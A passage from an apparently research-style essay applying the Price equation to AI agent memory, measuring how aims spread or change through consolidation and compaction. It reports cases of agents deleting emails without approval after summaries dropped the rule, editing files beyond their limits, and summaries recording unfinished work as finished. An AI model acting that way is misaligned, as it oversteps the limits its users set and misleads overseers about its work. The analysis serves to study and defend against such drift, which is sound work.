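- The score belongs to the entry in combination with a particular model and set of tasks. If the developer switches models between rounds, every score may change without a word of the store changing, and the difference would appear as transmission. The analyst should use one model to score both the old and the new store.
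- Entries can cover for each other. If two notes both lead the agent to promote the newsletter, removing either one may have no effect, so both would score zero. Showing the model one note at a time avoids this, but that is not how the agent normally reads its memory.
- Testing 200 entries on ten tasks, with five runs each, takes 10,000 runs.

A reasonable compromise is to score every entry as 1 or 0 from its text, then test a random sample of entries for their effect on the agent's behaviour. If entries that score 1 don't change what the agent does, the score is measuring only their wording.

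### Merged entries

The derivation by hand assumed that each new entry had one ancestor. Consolidation constantly breaks this assumption, because one of its purposes is to merge overlapping notes. The usual solution is fractional parentage, which gives each parent a share of the new entry, with the shares adding up to 1. An old entry's copy number is then the sum of its shares in all the new entries, which may not be a whole number.

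The division matters. If a job merges "Increase newsletter sign-ups" with "Draft the December issue" to produce "Draft the December issue to attract new subscribers", the aim frequency rises from 0.5 to 1.

| Sign-ups note's share of the merged note | December note's share | Selection | Transmission |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | +0.50 |
| 0.8 | 0.2 | +0.30 | +0.20 |
| 1 | 0 | +0.50 | 0 |

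If we credit the merged note equally to both earlier notes, the aim spread because the December note acquired it. If we credit it only to the sign-ups note, the aim spread because the December note left no descendants. A log could show that the model read both notes before writing the merged one, but not which row of the table is right.

Setting the shares by how closely each old note resembles the new one tends to count transmission as selection, because notes with the aim resemble each other. Equal shares are a better default, provided the analyst also reports how much the terms change under other plausible shares. No rule for setting the shares should use the aim score.

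Borgstede's *A generalized Price equation for fuzzy set-mappings* gives an equation for cases like this. A fuzzy set is one that things can belong to by degrees. In Borgstede's version, an item can belong partly to the earlier population and partly to the later one, and any two items can be related to any degree from 0 to 1. The shares of ancestry can also differ between descendants. In honeybees, for example, a daughter gets half of her genome from each parent, while a son gets all of his from his mother.

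If every new entry's shares add up to 1, and we divide copy numbers by their mean, Borgstede's equation becomes:

Δp = Cov(w, z) + average over new entries of (the entry's score − its parents' average score)

The parents' average is weighted by their shares, which lets an analyst working with real data calculate the transmission term by going through the new store one entry at a time. With equal shares, the parents of the December note average 0.5 and the note scores 1, so transmission is +0.50, as in the table.

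Partial membership could also be useful for memory. A note at line 240 of Claude Code's index is in the store but doesn't load at the start of a session. An analyst interested in what the agent reads could set each note's degree of membership to the share of sessions in which the note reaches the model.

Borgstede presents the classical equation as limited to one parent per descendant, while Frank's ordinary definitions allow a descendant to be assigned in shares to several parents. They differ mostly in presentation, because the arithmetic is the same whenever the shares add up to 1.

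### Entries with no ancestor

Some new entries have no parents in the store, such as a note the agent makes when a customer complains about delivery times. *Foundations of Ecological and Evolutionary Change* (2025) explains why such arrivals are awkward. An ecologist counting a population can simply add the number of immigrants, but the Price equation links descendants to ancestors, and an immigrant has no ancestor in the old population.

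Kerr and Godfrey-Smith (2009), in *Generalization of the Price Equation for Evolutionary Change*, solved the problem by recording the number of connections between each individual ancestor and each individual descendant, and allowing that number to be zero. The Price equation is a special case of theirs. Frank gives a simpler version, which is enough for most memory stores. If new entries make up a share n of the new store, and a proportion q of them carry the aim, then:

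**Δp = (1 − n) × (selection + transmission) + n × (q − p)**

The selection and transmission terms are calculated as usual, as if the entries with ancestors were the whole new store. The last term is positive if the aim is more common among the entries without ancestors than it was in the old store.

Suppose four of ten old notes carry the sign-ups aim, so p is 0.40. The new store also has ten notes, eight of them with ancestors. Four of those eight descend from notes with the aim, but two of those four have lost it. Among the eight, selection is 0.50 − 0.40 = +0.10, and transmission is 0.25 − 0.50 = −0.25. The other two notes are new, and both carry the aim, so n is 0.2 and q is 1.

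Multiplying by 0.8 gives +0.08 for selection and −0.20 for transmission. The new notes contribute 0.2 × (1 − 0.40) = +0.12. The total is zero, and four of the ten notes still carry the aim, because selection and the new notes together offset the loss from rewriting.

It can be hard to decide whether an entry is new. The bookshop agent's record "Added sign-up box to home page to grow the newsletter list" came out of a new task, but it might not have mentioned the newsletter list if the agent had not read its older sign-ups note. If both new notes in the example arose this way and the analyst counts them as descendants of notes with the aim, there are no newcomers, and six of the ten notes descend from carriers. Transmission stays at −0.20, but selection rises to +0.20 because it now includes all of the +0.12 previously assigned to new entries.

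This distinction may matter more than any other in a study of how an agent's aims spread. The first count leaves the source of the new notes open, and it could be the user, the task or the model. The second treats the old note as the source. An analyst who can't determine the source should report both counts.

Borgstede's equation also permits descendants without ancestors, but its terms then become hard to interpret. It scales all the relationships so that the average copy number is 1, even though some entries have no parents to contribute to that average. If a fifth of the store were new, the predicted score for an exact copy of a note with the aim would be 1.25 instead of 1. The terms would still add up, but a perfect copy would register as a loss. It is simpler to leave new entries out of that calculation and add n(q − p) afterwards.

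### Whether notes have parents at all

The same difficulties arise for human culture, where researchers have argued about them for longer. *Cultural transmission and the evolution of human behaviour* (El Mouden, André, Morin and Nettle, 2014) is one of the main attempts to apply the Price equation to culture. In Nettle's summary of the approach, a person can have any number of cultural parents, some more influential than others. Cultural fitness is the average strength of a person's influence on everyone in the next generation, rather than a number of descendants. People learn playground games from their peers and science from their teachers, so each person has a separate fitness for every trait.

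Fractional parentage applies the same idea to notes. Treating traits separately needs care, because if the analyst always traces parentage by following the aim, no note can acquire the aim from a parent that lacked it, which rules out gains through rewriting by definition. A note without the aim also has no obvious parent. An analyst studying the sign-ups aim would run into these problems by giving the sign-ups note full parentage of the merged December note, on the grounds that the aim came from that note and the task came from the other parent.

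By 2017 Nettle had become sceptical of the larger project. In genetics, descent runs one way and is the same for every trait, but ideas can also pass from learner to teacher. Nettle learned about science from the biologist Melissa Bateson, changed what he had learned and influenced Bateson in return. Treating each of them as a new individual after every change of mind makes descent run one way again, but it also makes Bateson one of her own cultural grandparents. Old articles go on influencing people even after their author has forgotten what they say. People may also choose whom to copy based on the traits they see, which no one can do with genetic parents.

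It can also be hard to identify a trait's ancestor, as in Nettle's example of his local cross-country running league. The league recently adopted divisions with promotion and relegation, similar to football's. The ancestor of that rule could be the league's previous rules or football's divisions, depending on what counts as the trait. If men and women eventually run the same distance, the change will have come partly from a concern for equality that has nothing to do with running. Nettle compares this to inheriting the length of your nose from your father's nose and your mother's sense of humour.

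Software logs deal with some of this. Each version of a memory store is a separate object with a date, so an older version can be the ancestor of a newer one but never the reverse. Two agents that edit each other's notes are in much the same position as Nettle and Bateson, but the software can record the order of every edit. A developer who controls the pipeline can also save the exact text that the model read before it wrote a note. No one could make such a list for a scientist. (OpenAI's encrypted compaction items are an exception, because the developer can't read the text they contain.)

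The log only narrows down the possible ancestors. A consolidation job may read an entire store and 100 transcripts before it writes a sentence, and the log doesn't record how much each entry or transcript contributed. Borgstede concedes that such influence will often be difficult to measure in practice. Rerunning the job without a particular entry would give some evidence, but each entry tested would require another run.

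Other influences don't pass through the store. A model trained on a lot of marketing advice might write "grow the mailing list" for any small shop. An aim can also leave the store and come back. If someone deletes every note about newsletter sign-ups, the sign-up box is still on the home page, and an agent that reads the page next month may conclude that the newsletter is important. The log would record that the agent read the page, but the agent's inputs would not include the deleted note that led to the box. This resembles Nettle's example of the forgotten articles.

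The analyst also can't tell from a log alone what counts as the same aim. "Get more Instagram followers" might be a descendant of "Increase newsletter sign-ups" that has lost the aim, or one that has kept a broader aim of reaching more customers. As with the running league, the analyst has to define the aim in writing before scoring anything.

Uncertain ancestry does not always change the conclusion. In the example with two new notes, selection was positive whether they had no ancestors (+0.08) or descended from notes with the aim (+0.20), and the rewriting term was −0.20 in both cases. A developer could start fixing the rewriting without knowing where the new notes came from.

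## Measuring selection: which entries are kept, retrieved and copied

Several decisions affect an entry's copy number. The software may delete the entry, the agent may read it often or never, and a model may merge it with another entry or copy it into a second file. The selection term combines the effects of these decisions in one number. If it shows that sign-ups notes leave more descendants than other notes, the developer still has to find out which decision is responsible.

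### Copy number, stage by stage

An old entry's copy number can be written as:

**w = s + r × c**

Here s is the number of descendants the entry would leave if the agent never retrieved it during the round, r is the number of times the agent retrieves it, and c is the average number of extra descendants per retrieval.

Retrieval counts as selection only when c is not zero. Suppose that in thirty sessions the bookshop agent reads the note about Sunday closing. If it writes nothing based on that note, and the software deletes notes without regard to how often they are read, the thirty retrievals leave the copy number unchanged. By contrast, reading the sign-ups note led the agent to write a second note with the same aim.

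Survival without retrieval involves two stages of its own. Let k be 1 if the entry survives deletion and 0 if it doesn't. Let d be the change in its number of descendants when a model rewrites what is left: +1 if the job copies the entry into a second file, or −0.5 if it merges the entry with another in equal shares. Then s = k + d, and because the covariance of a sum is the sum of the covariances:

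**Cov(w, z) = Cov(k, z) + Cov(d, z) + Cov(r × c, z)**

Dividing each part by mean w gives the contributions of deletion, rewriting and retrieval to the selection term.

Suppose four of ten notes carry the sign-ups aim. The software deletes one of these four and two of the other six. The consolidation job then merges two sign-ups notes into one, and the agent adds four new notes that it wrote after reading older ones.

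| Stage | Four sign-ups notes | Six other notes | Part of the selection term |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left after deletion | 3 | 4 | +0.02 |
| Change through rewriting | −1 | 0 | −0.06 |
| Added through retrieval | +3 | +1 | +0.14 |
| Total descendants | 5 | 5 | +0.10 |

Mean w is 1, so each figure in the last column is p × (1 − p), here 0.24, times the difference between the averages for sign-ups notes and other notes. Merging duplicates lowered the aim's frequency, but the notes written after retrieval raised it by more.

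The retrieval part can be large because the agent reads carriers more often or because each reading leaves more copies. Suppose the agent retrieved the sign-ups notes 12 times and the others 4 times. Each group then gained one note per four retrievals, so the whole +0.14 comes from more frequent reading, and the remedy is to change how the software ranks notes for retrieval. If only 6 retrievals had produced the three new sign-ups notes, about half of the effect (+0.065) would come from the higher number of copies per retrieval, and the developer should also look at what the agent writes down after reading them. (The exact split multiplies each difference between the groups by the average of the other quantity.)

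Admission is the decision whether to store a new note. It affects c when the note descends from one the agent retrieved, and it affects the separate term for new entries when the note has no ancestor. To study the admission filter itself, an analyst can treat the candidate notes as the old population and give each one a copy number of 1 if the software stores it and 0 otherwise.

### Rules for keeping and retrieving entries

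OpenAI's Codex favours memories that the agent uses. Each of these memories comes from one past conversation. According to OpenAI, consolidation takes a limited number of them, ranked by usage count and then by recency. It leaves out memories that have gone unused for too long, but uses the creation date for those with no recorded use, so new memories can still be selected. Daniel Vaughan's *Memory Lifecycle Management* (2026), a guide to the feature, explains that the count rises each time the agent cites a memory. For Codex, r should therefore count citations, since reading a memory without citing it does not raise its usage count.

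Codex used to select the most recent memories, until a code change titled *feat: use memory usage for selection* introduced the current rule. An old note about sign-ups that the agent cites every week could have dropped out under the earlier rule, but now ranks near the top. Both rules only sort logged numbers, so a developer could apply each to the same memories and compare the resulting selection terms without running a model. Having a written rule also helps in estimating s. A log shows whether an entry survived, but not whether it would have survived unread. To find out, the analyst can set the entry's usage count to zero and sort again.

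OpenClaw's *Dreaming* documents a stricter rule. OpenClaw is an open-source personal assistant whose consolidation feature, off by default, promotes short-term notes to a long-term MEMORY.md file. A note must reach set minimums for its overall score, the number of times it was recalled and the number of distinct queries that retrieved it, so this process can't promote a note that has never been retrieved. The distinct-query requirement probably favours broad aims, since "grow the business" is relevant to more tasks than "ask before emailing customers".

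Measurement can interfere with this process. OpenClaw's *Memory*, the manual for its memory commands, explains that searches record recalls, which count towards promotion when the feature is on. A developer who keeps searching for "newsletter sign-ups" to see how common the aim is could help spread it.

Other systems score entries by more than use. Generative Agents, a 2023 simulation of human behaviour, retrieves memories by recency, relevance and importance. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes a variant that assigns higher importance to unpleasant memories when it stores them. The agent is then more likely to retrieve these memories and to write "reflections" in response, so the importance score can raise both r and the number of new entries that follow.

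*SuperLocalMemory V3.3* (2026) uses a forgetting curve in which an entry's retention after time t is exp(−t/S). The strength S depends on the entry's importance, its emotional salience, its number of confirmations, and the logarithm of one plus its number of accesses. An entry counts as forgotten once retention falls to 0.05, which takes about three times S. Because of the logarithm, the first access adds about eight times as much strength as the eleventh. Reading a popular note twice as often therefore extends its life only a little, while a note that is never read is forgotten much sooner.

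According to the survey *Toward Efficient Agents* (2026), Mem0 retrieves related entries and then has a model choose an operation such as adding, updating or deleting. An updated entry still has one descendant, so any change in its aim counts as transmission. Since the model acts on retrieved entries, retrieval can expose an entry to deletion, which makes c negative.

The survey also warns that fixed rules may remove rare but critical memories. For example, if an agent emails customers only twice a year, a rule based on frequency of use will tend to delete the note "Never email customers without approval", however important it is on those two days.

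### Experiments with storing and deleting

Some systems copy entries through retrieval on purpose. *Memory Tax* (2026) tests a store that saves past queries and the evidence they retrieved as material for later searches. Copying can also happen unintentionally. Xiong, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents*, studied three agents that save each finished task with its solution and retrieve similar ones as examples. When a new task closely resembled an old one, the agent's output tended to resemble the old output. If the agent then saved the new output, the store gained a partial copy of the old record, including any errors.

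The rule for storing entries had a large effect on the accuracy of one agent, which answered questions about health records and started with 100 solved examples in memory. With no additions, it answered 17 per cent of questions correctly. When it saved every attempt, it ended with 2,411 entries and 13 per cent accuracy. When it saved only solutions that matched the correct answer, it ended with 1,012 entries and 39 per cent accuracy. Deleting the entries it seldom retrieved then cut the store to 302 with no loss of accuracy.

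That result seems to favour deletion by use, though accuracy on these questions would not reveal the loss of a rule that the agent rarely needs. The effect of deletion also depends on how well results are judged. Xiong and colleagues tried deleting records that had led to poor results. For an agent that detects network attacks, this raised accuracy from 63 to 68 per cent when the correct answers determined which results were poor, but lowered it from 61 to 53 per cent when a language model did. These experiments show that storage rules strongly affect which records survive, but they don't provide a selection term for any aim, because nobody scored the records for aims.

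Rules based on past use can also reinforce themselves. *MEMOIR* (2026) points out that memories the agent has already retrieved get more opportunities to earn credit, and its system adds a bonus for those the agent has rarely seen. *When to Forget* (2026) simulated a similar loop, which corrected itself over 10,000 episodes because frequently retrieved memories lost credit when they led to failures. But the simulated environment never changed, so this result is only mildly reassuring.

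### How many rules a summary keeps

In a running session, the summary usually determines what survives. Wang and colleagues built CONPACT, a test suite that measures how often summaries keep users' side constraints. They insert a constraint into a conversation or agent log of about 100,000 tokens, compact the text, and ask a judge model whether the result still states the constraint. The methods they tested kept 17 per cent of the constraints on average. No method kept more than 28.6 per cent of a separate set of 126 constraints that people had written in real software issues.

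In Wang and colleagues' inbox experiment, the agent deleted emails without approval in 30 of 100 sessions after compaction and in none before it. In 28 of those 30 sessions, the summary had dropped the constraint against doing so. Wang and colleagues argue that summaries are more likely to keep whatever the agent needs to continue its task. This is plausible, but they don't report a matching survival rate for task goals, so their figures give only one of the two rates needed to calculate a selection term.

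Salle and colleagues found that models differed widely in how many rules their summaries omitted on ProgramBench, a benchmark in which an agent must rebuild an existing program from scratch. The opening message contains three rules against cheating: do not copy the original, do not use the internet, and write an original implementation. On average, GPT-5.3-Codex omitted 2.73 of the three rules from its summaries, GPT-5.4 omitted 1.76, and Claude Opus 4.6 omitted 0.51. The summary prompt included an explicit instruction to provide constraints that should persist.

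Across the three models, an average of 0.92 rules were missing after the first compaction and 1.93 after the tenth. Some of this increase probably comes from a changing mix of models, because the two GPT models compacted far more often than Claude and so wrote most of the later summaries. The effect of the omissions on behaviour is also unclear. Agents broke a rule after 0.6 per cent of the summaries that omitted it and 0.3 per cent of those that kept it, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

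A constraint's chance of survival also depends on how and where the user states it. In one of Wang and colleagues' tests on tool-using agents, summaries kept 36 per cent of constraints from the start of the log, 57 per cent from the middle and 80 per cent from the end. Introducing a constraint as important raised retention from 24 to 38 per cent with the same summarizer. With the same prompt, GPT-5.4-mini kept 98 per cent of constraints in research logs but only 7 per cent in long chats.

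Copy number therefore depends on more than the aim itself. If users state their rules at the start of a session and the agent writes down its own goals near the end, a summary may keep the agent's goals over the users' rules just because the goals come later, though nobody appears to have tested this.

### Loss without selection

A summarizer that drops half of every kind of entry produces no selection, but the agent still loses half of its safety rules. A developer who cares about a rule should therefore report both the selection term and the number of copies that survive.

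In *The Compaction Cliff in Long-Running AI Agent Memory*, Zerhoudi, Mitrović and Granitzer (2026) tested whether summarizers treat some rules differently from others. They took instruction files for AI agents from public code repositories and had four models, two from OpenAI and two from Anthropic, compress them. The prompt told the models to keep every safety rule and procedural command word for word. At half the original length, the models kept 45 to 53 per cent of safety rules and 77 to 83 per cent of procedures. Claude Sonnet 4.6 kept 53 per cent of safety rules after one round of compression and 10 per cent after five.

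A comparison in the same paper casts doubt on reading the gap between rules and procedures as strong selection against rules. On a larger set of files, the researchers also tried keeping only the first or only the last half of the text.

| Method, at half the original length | Safety rules kept | Procedures kept |
|---|---|---|
| Four language models | 45–53% | 77–83% |
| First half of the text only | 50% | 82% |
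| Last half of the text only | 58% | 80% |

The two halves don't overlap, so their rates should add up to no more than 100 per cent unless a file repeats itself. They add up to 108 per cent for safety rules and 162 per cent for procedures. The researchers' automatic test checks whether an item's key words survive, and many procedures probably passed because the same words occur elsewhere in the file. Most of the apparent selection against rules may therefore come from the scoring. The models did about as well as cutting the file in half, which fits the paper's explanation that they shorten safety rules at the same rate as the surrounding text.

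The absolute loss of rules is better supported, though its exact size is uncertain. The researchers cut off any summary that exceeded its length limit before scoring it, so the cut, rather than the model, may have caused some of the losses. The paper's limitations section also gives a survival rate of 19 to 42 per cent after one round, which conflicts with its main results.

Zerhoudi and colleagues tested retrieval separately by mixing 33 passages of a shop's policy, 22 of them rules, with 1,000 unrelated scientific documents. An ordinary search by similarity of meaning returned 67 per cent of the applicable rules in its top 20 results and 91 per cent in its top 50. When language models chose 50 results from the search's top 100, they found only 53 to 73 per cent. These results concern r, which would affect copy number only in a system like Codex, where use influences survival.

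### Carrying rules around the summarizer

Zerhoudi and colleagues propose a system called Knowledge Triage, in which a classifier labels each entry as a safety rule, procedure, belief, preference or past event. The software carries rules and procedures over unchanged and compresses the rest to fit the remaining space. If the rules and procedures don't fit, it flags the result as unsafe. At half the original length, the system kept every entry labelled as a safety rule, and after five rounds it still kept 96 per cent of them. Only about half of the beliefs and preferences survived, so the system selects strongly for rules, by design.

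Its weak point is the classifier. GPT-5.4-mini recognized nearly all safety rules phrased as commands, but only 62 per cent of those phrased as facts, such as "the patient is allergic to penicillin". When asked instead whether removing the entry could make some action unsafe, it recognized 90 per cent of them.

Wang and colleagues use a small model that reads only the user's messages, keeps a list of standing constraints and appends the list to each summary. This method preserved 90 to 95 per cent of constraints, while prompting the summarizer to preserve every constraint raised retention on the long chats to at most 38 per cent.

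The two remedies could affect an agent's self-written aims differently. Wang and colleagues' list excludes them, because the small model searches only the user's text for constraints. Knowledge Triage sorts entries by type, so "always promote the newsletter" in the agent's own notes might get the same protection as a rule from the shop's owner. The system gives less weight to text from tools and retrieval than to text from users, but that helps only if the software has recorded who wrote the note.

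### A selection term from real coding sessions

Salle and colleagues collected 269 constraints from real coding sessions and reported survival rates for different kinds of constraint in the same summaries, so we can do a complete calculation. Each constraint is a unit, and its copy number is 1 if the next summary preserves it and 0 if not. The trait is whether the constraint is a feature requirement, which specifies what to build.

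Feature requirements made up 96 of the 269 constraints, or 35.7 per cent. The summaries dropped 6.2 per cent of them, which leaves 90. They dropped 19 per cent of all constraints, which leaves about 218. The share of feature requirements among the survivors is therefore 90/218, or 41.3 per cent, and the selection term is 0.413 − 0.357 = **+0.056**. The formula for scores of 0 and 1 gives the same answer:

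0.357 × 0.643 × (0.938 − 0.740) / 0.810 = 0.056

The number 0.740 is the survival rate of the other 173 constraints, and 0.810 is the mean copy number.

| Kind of constraint | Before | Preserved | Share before | Share after | Selection term |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature requirements | 96 | 90 | 35.7% | 41.3% | +0.056 |
| Instructions about how to work | 39 | 25 | 14.5% | 11.5% | −0.030 |
| All others | 134 | 103 | 49.8% | 47.2% | −0.026 |

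If the surviving constraints keep their meaning and the summaries add no new ones, the selection terms equal the total changes. A shift of about six percentage points in one compaction is moderate, but it is a shift between kinds of user instruction, not between users' instructions and the agent's own goals.

### What "preserved" leaves out

The judge in this study labelled each constraint "preserved", "dropped" or "contradicted". Salle and colleagues counted the three contradicted constraints as dropped. Arguably, though, a contradicted constraint has a descendant with the opposite content, and in that case the loss belongs to transmission. Counting all three this way would change the selection term for feature requirements to +0.050 if none was a feature requirement, or to +0.064 if all three were.

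The verdicts also depend on which model is the judge. A second model classified 24.5 per cent of constraints as dropped, compared with 19 per cent for the first. Feature requirements were the least likely to be dropped with either judge, so the selection term for them remains positive, but its size could differ.

This kind of data doesn't record copy numbers above 1, because a summary that repeats a constraint in three places gets the same verdict as one that mentions it once. If a summary merges two constraints into one line, both count as survivors, although fractional parentage would give each a copy number of 0.5. The judge also received a list of old constraints to look for, so it could not detect any that the summary had invented.

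Finally, in selection data of this kind, a constraint can count as fully preserved after losing some of its force. Salle and colleagues' judge accepted anything that the summary stated or clearly implied. People who checked a sample of Zerhoudi and colleagues' results found that 28 per cent of the items that had passed the automatic test were weaker than the originals, mostly because a qualifier had disappeared.

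## Measuring transmission: how summarizing changes an aim

An entry that survives a compaction round can end up with a weaker aim, a broader aim, or an aim that nobody gave it. These changes make up the transmission term. The table gives an invented example of each main kind of change in the bookshop agent's memory.

| Change | Before | After | Sign in the transmission term |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weakening | "Never refund a customer without asking the owner" | "Be careful with refunds" | Negative for asking the owner |
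| Strengthening | "Mention the newsletter where it fits" | "Always promote the newsletter" | Positive for promoting the newsletter |
| Loss of a condition | "Discount old stock if the owner agrees" | "Discount old stock" | Positive for discounting, negative for getting the owner's agreement |
| Generalizing | "Use short sentences on the children's page" | "Use short sentences on the website" | Positive for short sentences |
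| Temporary instruction becomes a standing one | "No Instagram posts until the new logo is ready" | "No Instagram posts" | Positive for staying off Instagram, but only once the logo is ready |
| Observation becomes a goal | "Few customers buy gift cards" | "Sell more gift cards" | Positive for selling gift cards |
| Unstated aim appears | "Reply to the customer about the late order" | "Reply to the customer about the late order and suggest another book" | Positive for selling more books |

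The sign of the transmission term depends on which aim the analyst scores. Dropping "if the owner agrees" strengthens the permission but removes its limit, so the analyst should score the two separately. For the Instagram rule, both versions lead to the same behaviour until the logo is ready, so a behavioural test has to include tasks from after that date.

*Slipstream* gives a real case of a lost limit. An agent had finished editing a.py and was supposed to leave b.py untouched. After compaction, the instruction was to remove a function everywhere. The agent did, and the code broke. The task goal had survived and even grown, so an analyst who scored only that goal would have missed the problem.

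Consolidation seems especially prone to this kind of change because it is meant to turn particular events into general lessons. The survey *Memory in the Age of AI Agents* (2025) calls one risk "information smoothing", the loss of unusual events and exceptions as the model abstracts. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026) found in *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs* that abstraction can remove the conditions under which a lesson applies, and that the overgeneralized lesson then interferes with neighbouring tasks.

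### Do preferences intensify?

Losing a qualifier can make an aim weaker or stronger. In Zerhoudi and colleagues' human check, rules that lost a qualifier mostly ended up weaker than the originals. *Governing Evolving Memory in LLM Agents* (Lam, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a preference that grows stronger. "I like mild spicy food" becomes "likes spicy food" and then "loves very spicy food", until the agent suggests ghost pepper wings.

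This example is a plausible illustration, not a measurement. Lam and colleagues propose measuring such drift by converting the memory and the original record into lists of numbers that represent their meaning, then calculating the distance between them. That distance has no sign, so it can't distinguish a preference that faded from one that intensified, and it can't replace the transmission term. To test for intensification, a researcher would need to score the strength of many preferences before and after each summary and see whether the average rises. Until someone does, it is unclear whether summarizers usually exaggerate preferences, weaken them, or do both about equally.

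### Entries that the record does not support

There is better evidence that summaries add things. *Prune the Summary, Not the History* (2026) traced 35 failed agent runs back from the failed check to the action that caused it. In 29 of them, the action carried out a specific entry in the summary. The environment's earlier outputs did not support 22 of those entries and contradicted another 3. The sample contains only failures, so it can't be used to calculate a gain rate, and the runs came from just 10 task scenarios. Still, these entries clearly affected what the agents did. To limit the danger, Hermes, a system from Nous Research, adds a notice to every summary saying that the agent should treat it as background rather than as active instructions.

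An unsupported entry counts towards transmission only if it has an ancestor in the store. For example, "Sell more gift cards" has an ancestor if the model reworked it from "Few customers buy gift cards".

A summary can also record an unfinished task as finished. *Compaction as Epistemic Failure* (2026) documents this in Claude Code. When the system stopped a command that had run out of time, the compaction summary recorded its partial output as a confirmed result. Later sessions inherited the result without rechecking it, even when they used a different version of the model. According to the paper, the error occurred because the summaries did not distinguish text that had appeared on the screen from data the command had saved.

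This factual error can also remove an aim. Suppose the bookshop agent is importing 2,000 newsletter addresses and the command stops after 400. If "Import the newsletter addresses" becomes "Newsletter addresses imported", the entry has a descendant but the task goal is gone, so transmission is negative for that goal and the agent has no reason to finish the import in its next session.

### Bias and noise

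The transmission term is an average, so changes in opposite directions cancel. Suppose ten notes each score 0.5 for how strongly they lead the agent to promote the newsletter, and each leaves one descendant. A noisy summarizer raises five of the scores to 0.8 and lowers the other five to 0.2. Its transmission term is zero, although every score has changed by 0.3. A biased summarizer that lowers every score by only 0.1 has a transmission term of −0.10.

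The analyst should therefore report how much the changes vary as well as their average. The standard deviation of the change is 0.3 for the first summarizer and zero for the second. It is best calculated over individual descendants, not over each note's average. If a note has two descendants, one stronger than the original and one weaker by the same amount, the note's average change is zero even though both descendants changed.

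For yes-or-no scores, the loss and gain rates do the same job. Suppose half of the new entries descend from carriers of the aim, and the summarizer gets 20 per cent of entries wrong in either direction, so u and v are both 0.2. Transmission is −0.2 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0, but a fifth of the entries have gained or lost the aim. (Mistakes by whoever scores the entries can produce the same pattern.)

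Random errors don't always cancel. If only a tenth of the new entries descend from carriers, the same summarizer gives a transmission term of −0.2 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.9 = +0.16. It is no more likely to add the aim than to drop it, but nine times as many entries can gain the aim as can lose it. A rare aim can therefore spread through random errors alone, so a positive transmission term doesn't by itself show that the summarizer is biased toward the aim.

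### Missing text or changed text?

Zahn and Chana (2026), in *Facts as First-Class Objects*, ran two tests that help separate deletion from distortion. In the first, they gave Claude 2,000 invented facts about drugs and had it compress them from 111,000 characters to about 3,000. They then questioned it on 20 of the facts, chosen at random. Claude answered 40 per cent correctly, said it didn't have the information for the other 60 per cent, and gave no wrong answers. Zahn and Chana conclude that compaction is "lossy, not noisy". In the terms used here, most of the sampled facts left no descendants, and the rest came through unchanged.

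Twenty questions in a single run are weak evidence for that conclusion. If a summary had corrupted a tenth of the facts, a test of this size would still show no wrong answers about one time in eight. The 40 per cent figure is also hard to believe, because it implies that 800 facts survived in 3,000 characters, or fewer than four characters per fact. When Zahn and Chana repeated the test with several models, Claude Sonnet 4.5 answered only 25 per cent of the questions correctly after twofold compression and none after fivefold compression or more.

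The second test is more closely related to aims. Zahn and Chana put 20 project constraints into an 88-turn conversation, stating each one once, in passing. The constraints included a retry limit of 7 instead of the usual 3 and a client's veto on the database software Redis. They summarized the conversation, then added more work and summarized again, for three rounds of summarizing in all. The results are averages over five runs.

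| Round | Total compression | Kept | Partly kept | Lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9-fold | 91% | 9% | 0% |
| 2 | 17-fold | 62% | 1% | 37% |
| 3 | 31-fold | 46% | 1% | 53% |

Only the "partly kept" column directly shows changed content. In the first round it accounts for all the damage. If a partly kept constraint scores 0.5, transmission in that round is −0.045. By the third round, 47 per cent of the constraints still had some descendant, and almost all of those were intact, so the change among survivors averages only about −0.01. The constraints partly kept in the first round may have disappeared later, but this is a guess because the averages don't track individual constraints.

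Zahn and Chana describe the result as a silent reversion to defaults, which could refer to two different events. A summarizer might rewrite "The retry limit is 7" as "The retry limit is 3". The constraint would then have a descendant with the wrong content, and the loss would count as part of transmission. Or the summarizer might omit the constraint, and the agent might choose 3 because programmers usually do. In that case the constraint would have a copy number of zero, and the default would come from the model, not the memory.

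The table supports the second explanation, with 53 per cent lost and 1 per cent partly kept. Wang and colleagues' inbox experiment fits it too, since most of the agents that deleted emails without approval were working from summaries that had dropped the rule. But Zahn and Chana chose only constraints that differed from the usual default, so any loss would look like a move towards defaults. Checking whether the summary gives a limit of 3 or no limit at all would settle the question.

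When a user's preference matches what a model does by default, the model's behaviour may not show whether the preference has been deleted from memory. Dennis, Shabahang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Inference-Only Deployment*, put ten long software conversations through three cycles of six-to-one compaction, adding new work each time, and then tested a small model on the original content. The model correctly answered 62 per cent of questions about the user's working preferences, such as running tests before calling a change finished and asking before destructive operations. But it answered 32 per cent correctly with no memory of the conversation, and 91 per cent with the full conversation. Compaction had therefore kept about half of the conversation's benefit (30 of 59 percentage points). For facts about the project, which are harder to guess, it had kept 29 per cent.

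An agent that always runs its tests will keep doing so after "Run the tests first" is gone from its memory. This is another reason to score an entry by the difference it makes to behaviour, rather than by the behaviour alone.

### Chains and attractors

Researchers can look for consistent bias by passing a text through a chain of rewrites, as in the game of telephone. The chain involves no selection, so any change in the average comes from transmission.

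In *When LLMs Play the Telephone Game*, Perez, Kovač and colleagues (2024) ran chains of 50 rewrites with six models, all now old. They started from 20 texts written by people and asked the models to rephrase each text without changing its meaning, to take inspiration from it, or to continue it. Toxicity, meaning rude or disrespectful language, soon fell almost to zero. The positivity of the texts changed little when the models rephrased them but shifted in the freer tasks. The effect on length varied by model, with GPT-3.5 tending to shorten texts and GPT-4o-mini tending to lengthen them.

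Perez and colleagues explain these patterns with attractors, an idea from research on human culture. An attractor is a value that texts approach from different starting points. To find one, they fit a straight line that predicts a text's final score from its initial score:

final score = I + s × initial score

The attractor's position is I / (1 − s), the score at which a text's score would not change. Its strength is 1 − s. At a strength of 0, a text keeps any initial advantage in score over other texts, and at a strength of 1, the starting text does not affect the final score.

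The same arithmetic works for an aim in a single compaction round. The aim frequency after rewriting is v + (1 − u − v) × p_s, which is also a straight line. The attractor's strength is therefore u + v and its position is v / (u + v), so the transmission term can be written as:

**transmission = (u + v) × (v / (u + v) − p_s)**

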